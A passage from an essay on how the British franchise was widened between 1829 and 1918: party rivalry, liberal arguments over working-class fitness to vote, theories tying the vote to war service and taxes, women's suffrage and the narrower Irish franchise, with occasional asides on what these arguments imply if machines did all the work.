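| Centre, west | 7,000 | 3,000 | Liberal |
| North suburb | 4,000 | 6,000 | Conservative |
| South suburb | 4,000 | 6,000 | Conservative |

The new map also hurt the Liberals because they had often put up a moderate Whig alongside a Radical in two-member seats, and now they had to choose between them. In 1885 the Liberals did well among the new county voters, as they had hoped, and the Conservatives did unusually well in the English boroughs.

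Acemoglu and Robinson treat 1884 as another reform that owed much to disorder. They quote the historian William Hayes, who thought the events of mid-November reflected "the importance of the battle out of doors". Basu and colleagues list it as a reform that succeeded without much popular pressure. Both descriptions are a little misleading, because the demonstrations were large but came after the House of Commons had passed the bill. They may have hurried Salisbury into a bargain, but they can't explain why the government introduced the bill. Salisbury asked for and got concessions on seats in exchange for his cooperation, and did not ask for the labourers to be refused the vote.

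### What the rivalry depended on

Party rivalry can give politicians a reason to extend the vote even when no one needs the new voters' work, taxes or military service. The Liberals of 1884 wanted farm labourers' votes, and would have wanted them just as much if machines had done the ploughing. In principle, politicians would also have this reason if people without the vote could not disrupt anything, although agitation probably helped push a reluctant government to act in 1867.

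Party rivalry can widen the vote only where an electorate already exists and the opposition can win. A ruler who holds no elections gains nothing by adding voters. The parties must also be willing to compete over the franchise. Palmerston and Derby both disliked reform and left the subject alone for years, until Palmerston died and Russell, who wanted reform, succeeded him.

Above all, the loser has to leave office. Russell resigned in 1866 after losing a single Commons vote by eleven, and Disraeli spent the next spring making concessions because the same thing could happen to him. Neither could govern without the Commons, because Parliament had to approve the government's funding and renew the army's legal authority every year. A ministry that ignored Parliament would soon have been asking taxpayers, officials and soldiers to obey unlawful orders.

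Party rivalry may depend on citizens after all. Ministers with their own revenue, and with machines to administer and police the country, could refuse to resign without asking many people to break the law for them. They would then have no reason to seek new voters, because the existing ones could no longer remove them.

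## The liberal case for and against working-class votes

A minister with nothing to fear from voters might still extend the vote because he thought it right. In the 1860s several leading politicians argued that justice required Parliament to give working men the vote, while their opponents replied that the question was not one of justice.

Reformers made three kinds of argument for extending the vote, often in the same speech. They argued that people have an equal right to a say in the laws they live under, that working men had shown through thrift, education and good behaviour that they were fit to vote, and that people who did the country's work and paid its taxes had earned a share in governing it. Under the first argument, everyone should have the vote. The second would give it only to those who pass a test set by others, and the third only to people for as long as they can contribute.

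### Gladstone's statement of 1864

In May 1864 Edward Baines, a Liberal MP for Leeds, asked the Commons to lower the borough threshold from £10 to £6. Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, spoke in favour, though he had fiercely opposed reform in his youth. In *Gladstone and Parliamentary Reform, 1832*, Partridge quotes his warning as a 21-year-old Oxford student that if popular opinion overawed the nobility, gentry and clergy, "the day of our greatness and stability is no more".

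*Universally respected admired disliked* (McGowan, 2021) reports rumours that Gladstone would say something startling in the 1864 debate. He did so by saying that every man who was not "presumably incapacitated by some consideration of personal unfitness or of political danger" was "morally entitled to come within the pale of the Constitution". The Spectator wrote that he had "exploded a mine" among the Liberals.

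The rest of the speech, in Hansard's *Borough Franchise Bill*, is much more cautious, and it limits this apparently equal right by fitness and by numbers. In his next sentence Gladstone ruled out "sudden, or violent, or excessive, or intoxicating change", and he later claimed the vote only for "a select portion of the working class". He was happy for working men to make up a third of town voters, but thought that two thirds might tempt them to grasp at "a monopoly of power".

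His more radical step was to reverse the burden of proof. He reckoned that fewer than one working man in fifty had the vote, and said that anyone who wanted to keep out the other forty-nine had to show they were unworthy of it. The next speaker objected that the person proposing a change has to justify it. The burden of proof mattered because whoever bears it usually loses when evidence is scarce, and MPs had little evidence about the men concerned. The same speaker complained that the bill would bring in up to 300,000 men "whom we do not know much about".

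### Bright and Mill

John Bright, the MP for Birmingham and the best-known Radical in Parliament, wanted the vote for householders and often held up America as a model. Lowe accused him of treating reform as a matter of justice and ignoring its consequences. But Bright was willing to compromise. In 1866 he said that some Conservatives had once accepted an £8 threshold, so only a pound separated them from the government's £7. Lowe answered that the pound meant 100,000 men. In March 1867 Bright also told the Commons that nearly every borough had a "residuum", a small class of very poor and dependent householders who would be better off without the vote.

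The argument that all men had an equal right to vote had more support outside Parliament. In 1865, according to Hansard, petitioners from Blackburn said that only a vote for every man would be just, but they asked for Baines's £6 threshold as a first step. They expected that threshold to raise the town's electorate from 1,845 to more than 7,000.

John Stuart Mill tried to combine all three arguments in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought anyone the state can tax, send to fight and compel to obey is entitled to have his opinion counted. He therefore wanted nearly every adult, including women, to have the vote. But he would have excluded people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, people who paid no taxes, and people on poor relief. He also wanted to give educated people extra votes, but not so many that they could outvote everyone else. He would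 have judged education by occupation, degree or examination, not by wealth.

Few MPs took up the scheme. One opponent of reform in 1865 mocked the idea of giving a vote to every man and woman who could do a sum. In 1866 Mill, by then an MP, made a simpler case for the Liberal bill. Working men had about a quarter of the borough votes, he said, but they were so spread out that other voters usually outvoted them.

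### Lowe's case against

Robert Lowe thought all this confused a means with an end. In his view, the vote was a means of getting good government, so Parliament should ask only whether new voters would improve the House of Commons. According to Hansard, he said in March 1866 that government "does not deal with justice" but "deals with expediency".

Lowe's best argument was about working people's economic contribution. Gladstone had pointed out that they earned £250 million a year and paid a third or more of the government's revenue. In a speech that April, reported in Hansard, Lowe replied that the Liberal bill would add only some of them to the electorate, 204,000 borough voters in total. If the £250 million were theirs, each would have about £1,200 a year and would hardly be working-class. If it belonged to the whole working class, it was a reason to enfranchise all of them. He made the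 same objection about taxes, which working people paid mostly on tea, sugar, beer, spirits and tobacco, so that even criminals and children contributed.

The logic is sound, but it only shows that contribution can't be used to decide which individuals should vote. A class's contribution could still entitle it to more representation than it had, which was roughly Mill's claim.

Lowe said that "venality", "ignorance" and "drunkenness" were worst among the poorest voters, so a lower threshold would at first increase corruption. He predicted that working men would later discover that they had a majority and start using it, with their trade unions already providing leaders and an organisation. On the government's figures, the bill would give the boroughs 330,000 working-class voters and 360,000 others, and rising rents would soon lift enough workers over the £7 line to put them in the majority.

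Lord Elcho, another Adullamite, expressed the fear of property owners when he said that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich" (quoted in Acemoglu and Robinson). In the towns Chapman studied, poorer voters held taxes down, but nobody could have known that in 1866.

Opponents also feared that they could never undo the change. The MP who spoke after Gladstone in 1864 called it an experiment "which once made can never be altered or reversed". Lowe said this was partly because the new voters might elect the Parliament that redrew the constituencies, and because MPs would come to resemble the people who chose them.

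Lowe's argument is flawed. He said that better-off workers did not need a new law because rising wages and rents were already bringing them over the £10 line. But if that continued, they would eventually get their majority under the old law too. He was also, as The Spectator complained at the time, too kind to the existing voters, many of whom took bribes.

Lowe and his allies insisted that a good workman could get the vote by renting a better house. Lowe cited glassworkers in Sunderland who earned £4 or £5 a week and lived in houses worth less than £10 a year. In the 1865 debate another MP calculated that a man could move from a £6 house to a £10 one by drinking a quart less beer a day. At sixpence a quart he would save about £9 a year, more than twice the extra rent. But a man who put the £9 in a savings bank and stayed in his £6 house would still have had no vote, so the £10 threshold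 was a poor test of thrift.

### The praise for Lancashire's cotton workers

MPs on both sides repeatedly cited the cotton workers of Lancashire. The American Civil War of 1861–65 had cut off their main supply of cotton, and mills had closed across the county. Hansard records one MP saying in 1866 that 500,000 men had come to depend on charity or the local rates, and had borne it with "heroism, dignity, and self-denial". Baines praised the workers for siding against the slave states even when people told them that recognising the Confederacy would bring back the cotton. Gladstone said they had shown the qualities that fit a man to vote, including "self-control, respect for order, patience under suffering" and "regard for superiors".

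This picture of good behaviour was somewhat idealised, since workers at Stalybridge had rioted in 1863 over the terms of their relief. Stephen Cave, who led the opposition to Baines's bill in 1864, argued that good behaviour showed people were satisfied with the institutions they had. He would presumably have called workers unfit to vote if they had rioted, so his reasoning gave them little chance of earning the vote through their conduct.

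The praise is still good evidence that workers' fitness to vote carried more weight as an argument than their contribution. MPs admired the cotton workers for how they behaved when nobody could use their labour and many were living at other people's expense. When Baines tried again in 1865, however, his seconder did ask for the vote as "a reward for faithful service", and mentioned the wealth that men like the railway engineer George Stephenson had created. The cotton crisis was also temporary, and everyone expected the mills to reopen.

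In 1867 Parliament kept the rule that barred people who had recently taken poor relief from voting. This would have shut out many of the unemployed spinners whom MPs called heroic.

Conservatives used the language of fitness too. Baines said that more than sixty of them had declared some sympathy for reform in a handbook of MPs, and he read out examples. These MPs favoured votes for the "steady, sober, and intelligent portion of the working classes", or for "educated industry". None of the entries he read mentioned taxes or an equal right to vote. Baines chose the entries to help his case, and candidates like to sound generous, but the entries show what a Conservative could safely say. Even Lowe agreed that nobody unfit should vote, so the two sides could argue about fitness.

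### Old ideas and late reforms

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that ideas did much to widen the vote. Rousseau and Thomas Paine had readers all over Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet elites took a long time to act on their ideas, and those in Germany and Sweden took longer than those in Britain and France. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrialisation, inequality and unrest fit the timing much better. But they accept that changing values mostly explain why British women later got the vote, because giving women the vote did not threaten to move wealth from rich to poor.

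The objection is strong against the argument from equal right, which was old and had little support in Parliament. It is weaker against the argument from fitness, because the evidence for fitness was new. Baines reported that one person in 17 in England and Wales attended a day school in 1818, and one in 7.7 in 1858. Newspaper circulation had risen from 38.6 million copies a year in 1831 to 546 million. (The 1831 figure counts tax stamps, so it leaves out illegal papers such as the *Poor Man's Guardian*.) An MP could therefore have opposed working-class votes in 1831 and supported them in 1864 without changing his principle.

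However, schools, newspapers and savings clubs also made workers better at organising, so the dates can't show whether MPs were impressed by working men or wary of them. How MPs voted can't show this either, because the Liberals who wanted a wider franchise also expected to gain from it.

Ideas about who was fit to vote help explain which men the Act of 1867 enfranchised, but not how many. The Act admitted settled householders and better-off lodgers and kept out men on relief, largely in line with those ideas. But Gladstone had wanted working men to be a third of town voters, and according to Acemoglu and Robinson the Act made them a majority in every urban constituency. Party bargaining explains that majority better than any principle does.

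Ideas also affected which alternatives to reform MPs were willing to accept. Gladstone reminded the Commons that after 1815 the government had answered unrest with spies, limits on the press and imprisonment without trial. He blamed panic over the French Revolution and called such methods foreign to English tradition. If enough MPs felt ashamed of repression, refusing reform became harder, even when the government was sure it could put down any unrest. This shame did not always extend overseas, as the public quarrel over Governor Eyre's conduct in Jamaica showed.

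Finally, MPs could believe that reform was safe. Gladstone said that working men usually followed their landlords and employers and did not vote as a class. The Amalgamated Engineers, a large trade union, had just asked him to let them keep their funds in the government's savings banks, which suggested that they were not planning to overthrow the government. An opponent replied that voters who always followed their superiors had no will of their own. But the belief that working men would follow their superiors made reform seem less risky, whether or not it was true.

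### What would be left if nobody needed workers

If machines did the work, contribution would fail as an argument. Working people could no longer point to £250 million in wages. Mill's rules would be worse than useless to them, because people who lived on government payments and paid no tax would lose their votes twice over. (Mill suggested a small tax on every adult to get round this, but a tax paid out of a government allowance would not contribute much.)

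The argument from fitness might survive, though much of the Victorian evidence for it came from working life, such as savings from wages, peaceful strikes and well-run co-operative shops. People without jobs would have to prove their fitness in other ways, to a government with less reason to educate them. Lowe's version of the argument is more dangerous still, because he wanted "the best machinery" for governing and valued voters only as part of it. If an AI system governed better than an elected Parliament, his reasoning would justify taking the vote from everyone, including the rich.

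A ruler who believes in equal right, and thinks that having to obey the law entitles people to a say, would still think so if nobody needed their work. But the belief has to be strong enough to act on without fear of unrest, because rulers who could safely ignore a crowd would have no such fear. Gladstone himself appealed to that fear when he told the Commons that agitation by the working classes should be prevented "by wise and provident measures", and that shutting them out might drive them to unite against everyone else.

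The Commons debated reform in 1864 under very little pressure for it. An opponent counted two petitions for reform in 1862, with 1,097 signatures in total, and none in 1863. Gladstone declared his principle anyway, either because he believed it or, as the same opponent alleged, because an election was coming. The Commons rejected the bill.

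## Those left out in 1884, and the vote as a return for war service and taxes

For more than thirty years after 1884, Parliament left the franchise almost unchanged. No woman could vote for an MP, and neither could about two in five men. Basu and colleagues estimate that 58 per cent of men had the vote in 1906 and 61 per cent in 1914.

Britain depended on many of the people without votes, including domestic servants, mill girls and private soldiers, so they are a good test of the theory that rulers give people the vote in return for military service and taxes. The theory explains the Act of 1918 much better than the Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884.

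### How a man could miss the vote

Most voters qualified as householders. A man had to have occupied his home for the twelve months up to 15 July, and he or his landlord had to have paid the rates. The home could be a single room if the landlord let out the whole building and kept no control over it. Parish officials called overseers listed householders without waiting for them to apply.

If the landlord lived in the building and controlled its front door, the tenant counted as a lodger, and the vote was much harder to get. His rooms had to be worth £10 a year unfurnished, about 3s 10d a week, and he had to claim his vote again every summer. In 1902 only about 126,000 of the 5.4 million entries on the registers of England and Wales were for lodgers.

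The law itself excluded some men, however well officials kept the register. A man could qualify through a house that came with his job only if his employer did not live there too, which allowed a gamekeeper in his cottage to vote but not the butler in the big house. A soldier who shared a barrack room did not qualify because he had no separate home. A son living with his parents was not the householder, so he could vote only if his room met the test for lodgers. Men who received poor relief also still lost their vote, unless the relief was medical.

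Men also lost the vote by moving house. A householder could move within his borough or county division and stay on the list, but a lodger who changed houses lost his vote for the year. Anyone who moved to another constituency had to start his twelve months' residence again. A miner who arrived at a new coalfield in August 1890 had not lived there for twelve months by July 1891, so he could not qualify until July 1892 and then had to wait for the new register.

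Historians disagree about how far these rules shut out the working class in particular. Davis, in *The Enfranchisement of the Urban Poor in Late-Victorian Britain*, describes an influential 1976 essay by Colin Matthew, Ross McKibbin and John Kay. They estimated that about 30 per cent of men were missing from the register, and argued that most of these men were working-class and that industrial boroughs had the lowest proportion of men registered. In their view, giving these men the vote in 1918 allowed the Labour Party to replace the Liberals as the main party of the left.

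*The Borough Franchise after 1867* finds that the law was more open than historians had claimed, but that inadequate registration made it harder for men to use the rights they had. The results were arbitrary, and voters came from a surprisingly wide range of backgrounds. The men without votes therefore included some who were entitled to vote but had not been registered, as well as those Parliament had excluded.

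Bad registration was partly a political choice, though, because both parties knew about it and argued over the remedy. When a Liberal government proposed new rules in the 1890s, an opponent told the Commons that they had "not been made exactly with the view of improving the electoral system", according to Hansard.

Men with property in several constituencies still had a vote in each. In 1902 England and Wales had nearly half a million county votes based on ownership, about four times the number of lodger votes. Basu and colleagues' figures for bills to abolish plural voting imply about 600,000 extra votes across the United Kingdom. Nobody had an exact count, and in 1910 a minister, Charles Masterman, told the Commons that the registers contained "an unknown number of duplicate entries" (Hansard, 1910).

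### A model of votes for soldiers

The sociologist Max Weber wrote that the basis of democratization "is everywhere purely military in character". He thought that rulers who needed ordinary men to fight had to arm them, and that these men gained political power as a result.

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A government can force a man into uniform, but it can't easily make him fight hard, because officers catch only some of the men who shirk. He needs a reason to make the effort, and a rich elite has to decide what to offer him. The model works as follows:

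1. The country is at war, in an uneasy peace just after a war, or in a settled peace. A new war is more likely during the uneasy peace.
2. During a war, the elite promises the soldiers nothing, or a share of future taxes, or the vote once the war is over.
3. Each soldier decides whether to fight hard. Anyone caught shirking gets no share of taxes in future. If enough men fight hard, the country wins. If not, the enemy conquers it and takes part of everyone's income for ever.
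4. In peacetime the elite keeps its promise or breaks it. If it breaks it, nobody fights hard in the next war, and the country loses.

A promise of money has the commitment problem described in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because the elite has to keep paying in peacetime. But it has to grant the vote only once, just after a war, when it most fears another.

Suppose, as in the earlier example about revolution, that a rich person earns 3 units a period, or 2 if poor voters set the taxes, and that people value next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's. An income of 2 for ever is worth 20. Suppose also that the chance of war in the next period is one in two just after a war but one in ten in settled peace, and that soldiers will fight hard only for nearly as much as democracy would give them. These are invented numbers, but they show how the elite's choice depends on what it would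 lose by defeat:

| Share of income lost by defeat | Value to the elite of keeping its promise | Of breaking it just after a war | Of breaking it in settled peace | What soldiers will believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 22.8 | 24.9 | no promise |
| 65% | 20 | 18.4 | 21.7 | a promise of the vote |
| 90% | 20 | 13.9 | 18.5 | a promise of money |

If defeat would cost the elite 90 per cent of its income, it fears defeat enough to keep paying transfers after the war, so it can offer soldiers money and hold on to power. At 65 per cent, it would keep a promise of the vote but stop paying transfers once peace had settled, so only the vote will make soldiers fight. At 40 per cent, it would break either promise. It might still wish it could bind itself, because during the war a believable promise of the vote would be worth 21 to a rich person, compared with about 19 if the country loses.

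Ticchi and Vindigni argue that a moderate foreign threat leads to democracy, while a very serious one leads to a welfare state under the old rulers. They offer this as another reason why Germany built a welfare state while Britain extended the vote. Germany had enemies on both sides, whereas the sea protected Britain, as it did the United States. But Ticchi and Vindigni don't measure what each elite expected to lose, and seem to have inferred it partly from the outcome. Germany also fits less well than they suggest, since in 1917 the Kaiser promised Prussia a fairer franchise after the war.

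Their list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the world wars has a similar weakness. It includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, all neutral in the First World War. These countries had armies and may have feared invasion, but they were not repaying soldiers for fighting.

Broader studies give some support to the idea that the vote was a return for war service. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* finds some evidence that war led European countries to widen the vote, but stronger evidence that the threat of revolution did. *Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, finds no relationship between conscription and democratization "beyond extensions of the suffrage". This fits imperial Germany, where conscripts could vote but had little power.

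### Reform without a mass army

Between 1832 and 1884 Britain relied on volunteers for its army and navy, and most of the men who gained the vote had never served in either. A private in barracks usually had no vote even after 1884, so Parliament was not giving the vote to the soldiers it used.

Naval supremacy helps to explain this. Britain was hard to invade, so it did not need to put millions of men in uniform, yet Parliament still widened the vote three times. This is good evidence against Weber's claim that democratization has a military basis everywhere, but not against Ticchi and Vindigni's model, which applies only to conscript armies. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute the three Reform Acts to the threat of revolution and conflict within the elite.

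Britain's supremacy may have slowed reform. Ticchi and Vindigni quote the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who thought that the franchise grew haltingly in countries such as Britain that were less involved in European wars. By their figures, 18 per cent of Britain's whole population could vote in 1910, compared with 22 per cent in Germany and 29 per cent in France, which both had conscript armies. Conscription may have helped to widen the vote, but it was clearly not enough by itself, since Italy also had it and only 8 per cent of Italians could vote.

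Taxes don't explain the Reform Acts well either. Working people paid mainly through duties on goods such as beer and tea, which the government collected from importers and brewers. A labourer could avoid these duties only by giving up the goods, so he had little bargaining power, and no more than the women who consumed them. Local taxes mattered more, because from 1869 single women who paid rates could vote for their town council. Parliament thus accepted that a woman taxpayer had a claim to a say in local spending, but it did not accept the same claim for parliamentary elections.

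### Voters who would pay for a bigger navy

Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, connect taxes with the vote in a different way. In their model, the government spends only on arms, which it funds with a flat-rate income tax, and everyone in the country benefits equally from the territory those arms win. If the tax is 1 per cent, a man with £1,000 a year pays £10 towards the navy and a man with £50 pays ten shillings. The poorer man gets the same benefit for much less, so he votes for a bigger navy.

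Rival countries spend less because they expect the voters to keep funding ships. A rich elite can therefore gain by letting poorer people decide how much to spend. The elite pays more tax than it would choose to, but it wins more territory because its rivals hold back.

The leading power has the most to gain from widening the vote. In an example with three countries, the voter who decides military spending has an income of 0.4 in the leading country and 0.5 in each of the other two, after adjusting for how efficiently each country turns money into arms. When all three elites can choose a new deciding voter, the leading country's elite picks someone with an income of about 0.17, which means a much wider franchise. The other two elites pick voters with incomes of about 0.48, which widens the franchise only slightly.

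If this is right, Britain's supremacy abroad helped cause reform at home. As evidence, Vesperoni and Wärneryd quote Disraeli, who told a Conservative banquet in 1872 that the Act of 1867 rested on confidence in working people who were "proud of belonging to an Imperial country". But he said this five years after the Act, to an audience likely to welcome it, and there is little sign in the bargaining of 1867 that he chose voters for their views on Britain's power abroad.

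British taxes also differed from those in the model. A poor family could spend a larger share of its income on taxed goods than a rich one, so a bigger navy was not necessarily cheap for poor voters. Britain's rivals did not cut back on warships after 1884 either. Vesperoni and Wärneryd show that the more democratic great powers tended to be stronger, but they compare only four to eight countries at a time, and industrial wealth could explain both democracy and strength.

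In this theory, however, the elite wants poor people as voters, not as workers or soldiers, so it would still have a motive to extend the vote if machines did all the fighting. It would lose that motive if the country became so strong that it no longer had to deter anyone.

### Conscription and the Act of 1918

Britain relied on volunteers at the start of the First World War, but too few enlisted. By April 1916, 28 per cent of the pre-war workforce in manufacturing had volunteered, compared with over 40 per cent in finance, commerce and the professions. Men in the second group were more likely to have the vote, though many factory workers also had good reason to stay in essential jobs. Parliament introduced conscription for unmarried men aged 18 to 41 in January 1916 and for married men that May, including men who could not vote.

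The war had also made the electoral register useless. Soldiers overseas and munitions workers who had moved to other towns could not meet the twelve-month residence rule, so men could lose their votes by going to fight. The South West Heritage Trust's *Electoral registers* notes that officials made no new registers in 1916 and 1917. Even a government that did not want to widen the franchise would have had to change the law before holding a credible election.

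In October 1916 the government convened the Speaker's Conference, a cross-party group of parliamentarians under the Speaker of the House of Commons. In January 1917 it recommended votes for all men, and its report formed the basis of the Representation of the People Act, which became law in February 1918. According to Surrey History Centre's *Twentieth century franchise legislation*, a man now qualified by living in the constituency, or by occupying business premises there worth more than £10 a year. After the war, officials drew up the register twice a year, which shortened the wait for men who had moved.

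Several parts of the *Representation of the People Act* (1918) look like a return for military service. Men who had served in the war could vote at 19 instead of 21. The Act also accepted a serviceman's own statement that he would have qualified in a constituency if he had not been away, unless there was evidence against it. Conscientious objectors lost their votes for some years, until 1923 according to burtonlatimer.info, a local history site. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, too, a man caught shirking loses his share of the reward.

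| | December 1910 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Men on the register | 7.7 million | 12.9 million |
| Women on the register | none | 8.5 million |
| Total | 7.7 million | 21.4 million |

The effect of the war on Conservative MPs is clearer than its effect on Liberals. In 1909 the Commons voted on a bill that would have given nearly all men the vote. Of the English and Welsh Conservatives who opposed it, 54.5 per cent supported a motion for male suffrage in March 1917, and 83.3 per cent voted that June for the clause that introduced it. Basu and colleagues find that Conservatives who entered Parliament after 1910 voted in much the same way, so the arrival of more liberal members does not alone explain the change. They also say that the remaining opponents objected only to votes for women, which may explain why support was lower in March than in June.

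Basu and colleagues think MPs changed their minds because keeping men out had become more dangerous. In the spring of 1917 there were strikes in Britain, and a revolution had just overthrown the Russian tsar. These events may have influenced the votes in the Commons, but they can't explain the Speaker's Conference, which had reported before they happened.

The argument that soldiers got the vote in a bargain for their service also has problems. Britain conscripted men before it offered them the vote, and it changed the franchise nine months before the fighting ended, although under the model the franchise cannot change during a war. The Irish electorate nearly tripled, from 684,000 to 1.9 million, much as England's did, even though the government never enforced conscription in Ireland. Many Irishmen had volunteered, and a single law for the whole kingdom was simpler, but the Act clearly did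 more than reward conscripts.

Male suffrage might well have come without the war. Most Liberal MPs already wanted a much wider vote, and Liberal governments tried several times between 1906 and 1914 to abolish plural voting. Basu and colleagues find that the party's leaders were slower than its other MPs to support reform, which delayed it. The war probably brought male suffrage forward by years and let it pass with the support of Conservatives who would otherwise have opposed it.

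### Women as a test

In 1867 John Stuart Mill asked the Commons to include women in the franchise, and it refused. For the next fifty years the economy continued to depend on women's work, but they could not vote in parliamentary elections.

The terms of the 1918 Act fit badly with Ticchi and Vindigni's view that women were given the vote in return for their part in the world wars, when they took over the jobs of men who had gone to fight. A woman had to be at least 30 and either qualify as a local government elector, be married to one, or have a university degree. These rules excluded a munitions worker of 25 but admitted a woman of 60 who had done no war work, if her husband was a local elector.

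An article on History & Policy, a website where historians write about public affairs, gives different reasons for the age limit. England and Wales had 107 females for every 100 males in 1911, so equal terms would have made women a majority of voters. Some politicians proposed a limit of 35, and they also thought older women were steadier and less likely to become socialists. The property rule kept out many working-class women, including live-in servants and those in cheap lodgings. The article says women made up 43 per cent of the new electorate, though the registration figures imply about 40 per cent.

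History Today points out that Britain was unusual in setting such limits. France called up about a fifth of its population in the First World War, compared with 13 per cent in Britain, so it must have relied at least as heavily on women's work, but French women could not vote in national elections until after 1940.

Campaigners had made votes for women a major political issue before the war, but they had less direct influence on the decision to grant them. The historian Martin Pugh doubts that their campaign of 1916 changed politicians' minds. The militant Women's Social and Political Union, led by Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel, had "all but ceased to function", and Christabel spent six months of 1917 in the United States. Millicent Fawcett, who led the larger and law-abiding National Union, wrote to the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, in May 1916. He replied that he had no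 plans for a franchise bill, but that past controversies would not prejudice any such bill.

This encouraged Fawcett because Asquith had been a leading opponent of votes for women. War work may have mattered partly because it gave men like him a respectable excuse to change sides. The need for a new register also helped, since it put the franchise back before Parliament. Women had a much better chance of getting the vote through a bill the government needed than through one of their own. Politicians may also have feared that the militants would start again after the war. If so, the earlier campaign had more effect than its weakness in 1916 suggests.

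### Whether rulers had to need the new voters

Being useful to the state was not enough to win the vote. Women and soldiers in barracks had been useful but could not vote, and in 1918 young women working in the munitions factories still could not.

Britain also extended the vote when it did not need the new voters as soldiers. Parliament enfranchised millions of men between 1832 and 1884 without asking them to fight. After the First World War, Britain returned to a fully professional force, as Konstantinidis notes in a paper on military recruitment. Parliament still gave women the vote at 21, on the same terms as men, in 1928.

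It is harder to say whether rulers would give the vote to people they did not need. The best evidence that they would is a less famous change of 1918, when Parliament stopped barring people on poor relief from voting. Many of them were too old or too ill to work, and they cost the government money. But Parliament let them in under a rule for the whole adult male population, which had just supplied several million soldiers, and it never considered giving the vote to a population it could do without.

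## Ireland and Jamaica under the same Parliament

In 1829, three years before the first Reform Act, Parliament took the vote from more than four fifths of Ireland's county voters. In 1866, while MPs debated Gladstone's £7 threshold for voting in English boroughs, it accepted the end of Jamaica's elected assembly. Both places had a small landowning class that feared the people around it and could call on soldiers from Britain. English landowners in 1831 had no outside force to call on, so Ireland and Jamaica are a good test of how much reform came from a ruling group's need for local people to obey it.

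### How Ireland lost most of its voters

Ireland had its own parliament until 1801, when the Act of Union gave it seats at Westminster. Catholics could vote but could not sit as MPs. In the counties, as in England, voters needed a 40-shilling freehold. Landlords had created large numbers of these small freeholds because the holders usually voted as they were told. In 1828 the freeholders of County Clare disobeyed their landlords and elected Daniel O'Connell, the Catholic lawyer who led the campaign for Catholic emancipation, the right to sit in Parliament.

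Wellington could let O'Connell take his seat or declare the election void. Voiding it risked violence and possibly civil war, according to the Peel Web. He chose emancipation, on condition that the Irish county vote be restricted. On 10 March 1829 his home secretary, Robert Peel, brought in two bills together (Hansard, *Roman Catholic Relief Bill—and Irish Election Qualification Bill*). One admitted Catholics to Parliament. The other raised the Irish county qualification from 40 shillings to £10, which cut the county electorate from some 216,000 to perhaps 37,000, according to Barr's *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*.

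Faced with a possible revolt, Parliament let Catholics who were rich enough become MPs and took the vote from the poorer Catholics who had caused the crisis. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. Parliament did take it away in Ireland, and the revolt it had feared did not follow, presumably because emancipation had satisfied most of the people who might have led one.

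The loss was large even by the standard of the 1832 Act. About 179,000 Irishmen lost the vote in 1829, while the three Acts of 1832 added about 320,000 voters in the whole United Kingdom. Even after 1832 Ireland had fewer than half as many voters as in 1828. (The figure of 216,000 probably flatters the old system, since many of those freeholders had never been free to vote as they liked.)

| Year | County qualification | Borough qualification | Voters afterwards |
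|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 | £10 freehold | various | about 37,000 in the counties |
| 1832 | £10 freehold, with some leaseholders added | £10 householder | about 60,000 in the counties, nearly 30,000 in the boroughs |
| 1850 | occupier rated at £12 | occupier rated at £8 | about 163,500 |
| 1868 | unchanged | occupier rated above £4, or £10 lodger | 45,625 in the boroughs |
| 1884 | same as Britain | same as Britain | more than 700,000 |

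After 1832, one person in 116 could vote in the Irish counties, compared with one in 24 in the counties of England and Wales. In County Longford, 1,284 of 112,391 people had the vote, according to Collins's *‘REMEMBER YOUR SOUL AND YOUR LIBERTY’*. The Irish electorate then shrank because landlords were granting fewer leases, which had been one way to qualify, and because the Famine of the late 1840s killed or ruined many of the remaining voters. Only 250 people voted in one Meath election, and John Bright told the Commons that the Irish electorate had been "virtually extinguished".

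The Act of 1850 repaired some of this. It gave the vote to occupiers, whether or not they had a lease, and used the valuation for local taxes to decide who qualified. The Commons wanted a county threshold of £8 and the Lords £15. Hansard records that Russell, by then prime minister, proposed the £12 that became law. The new total on the rolls was probably 163,546. Barr writes that the Act added that many people, but he also says that one person in 40 could now vote, and 40 times 163,546 is about 6.5 million, roughly the population of Ireland at the time.

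### The Fenian rising and the Act of 1868

Ireland should have had its own reform bill in 1867, alongside England's. An Irish Reform League had started in Dublin in November 1866 and wanted votes for all men. It was tiny, but it had the wary approval of the Catholic archbishop, Paul Cullen, who cared little about the franchise and hoped that English radicals would help him end the privileges of the Protestant Church of Ireland. On 5 March 1867 the Fenians, a secret republican movement, attempted a national rising, which failed at once. Cullen's allies drifted away from the League because they now saw votes for all men as a way of giving rebels the vote.

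Protestants held the only large demonstration for the vote in Ireland. In mid-June about 4,000 people met in Belfast to demand household suffrage. Two thirds of them belonged to the Orange Order, a Protestant society loyal to the Crown, and one speaker claimed that only 300 of the town's 6,000 Orangemen could vote.

The next day Disraeli put off the Irish bill until the following year. He blamed the Fenians for "a very general feeling of distrust and danger". Barr is unconvinced, since the government had crushed the rising in March and kept promising a bill until June. He thinks Disraeli was protecting the English bill. Disraeli needed the votes of Irish Conservative MPs, who would support reform in England as long as it was not applied to Ireland.

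In 1867, Parliament extended the vote in England before Ireland, although Ireland had seen an armed revolt and England only meetings in a park. This doesn't fit well with the general idea that unrest brings reform, but it is compatible with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which rulers make concessions only to prevent a revolt that might succeed. The Fenians had no chance against the British army, so ministers could use the rising as a reason to give Ireland less.

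The Irish Act of 1868 was much narrower than England's. Householders in English boroughs no longer needed a house of any minimum value, but those in Irish boroughs needed one rated at more than £4. They also had to show that the rates on it had been paid, a requirement much like the safeguard Disraeli had abandoned in England. By one estimate, some 21,000 men in the Irish boroughs and 28,600 in the counties met the qualification in 1874 but had not registered.

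Ireland's counties kept their £12 threshold, and an attempt to lower it to £8 failed by 241 votes to 205. England's counties had the same threshold for occupiers after 1867, but it was harder to meet in Ireland, where rents were lower. The English counties also still had their 40-shilling freeholders, whose Irish equivalents had lost the vote in 1829.

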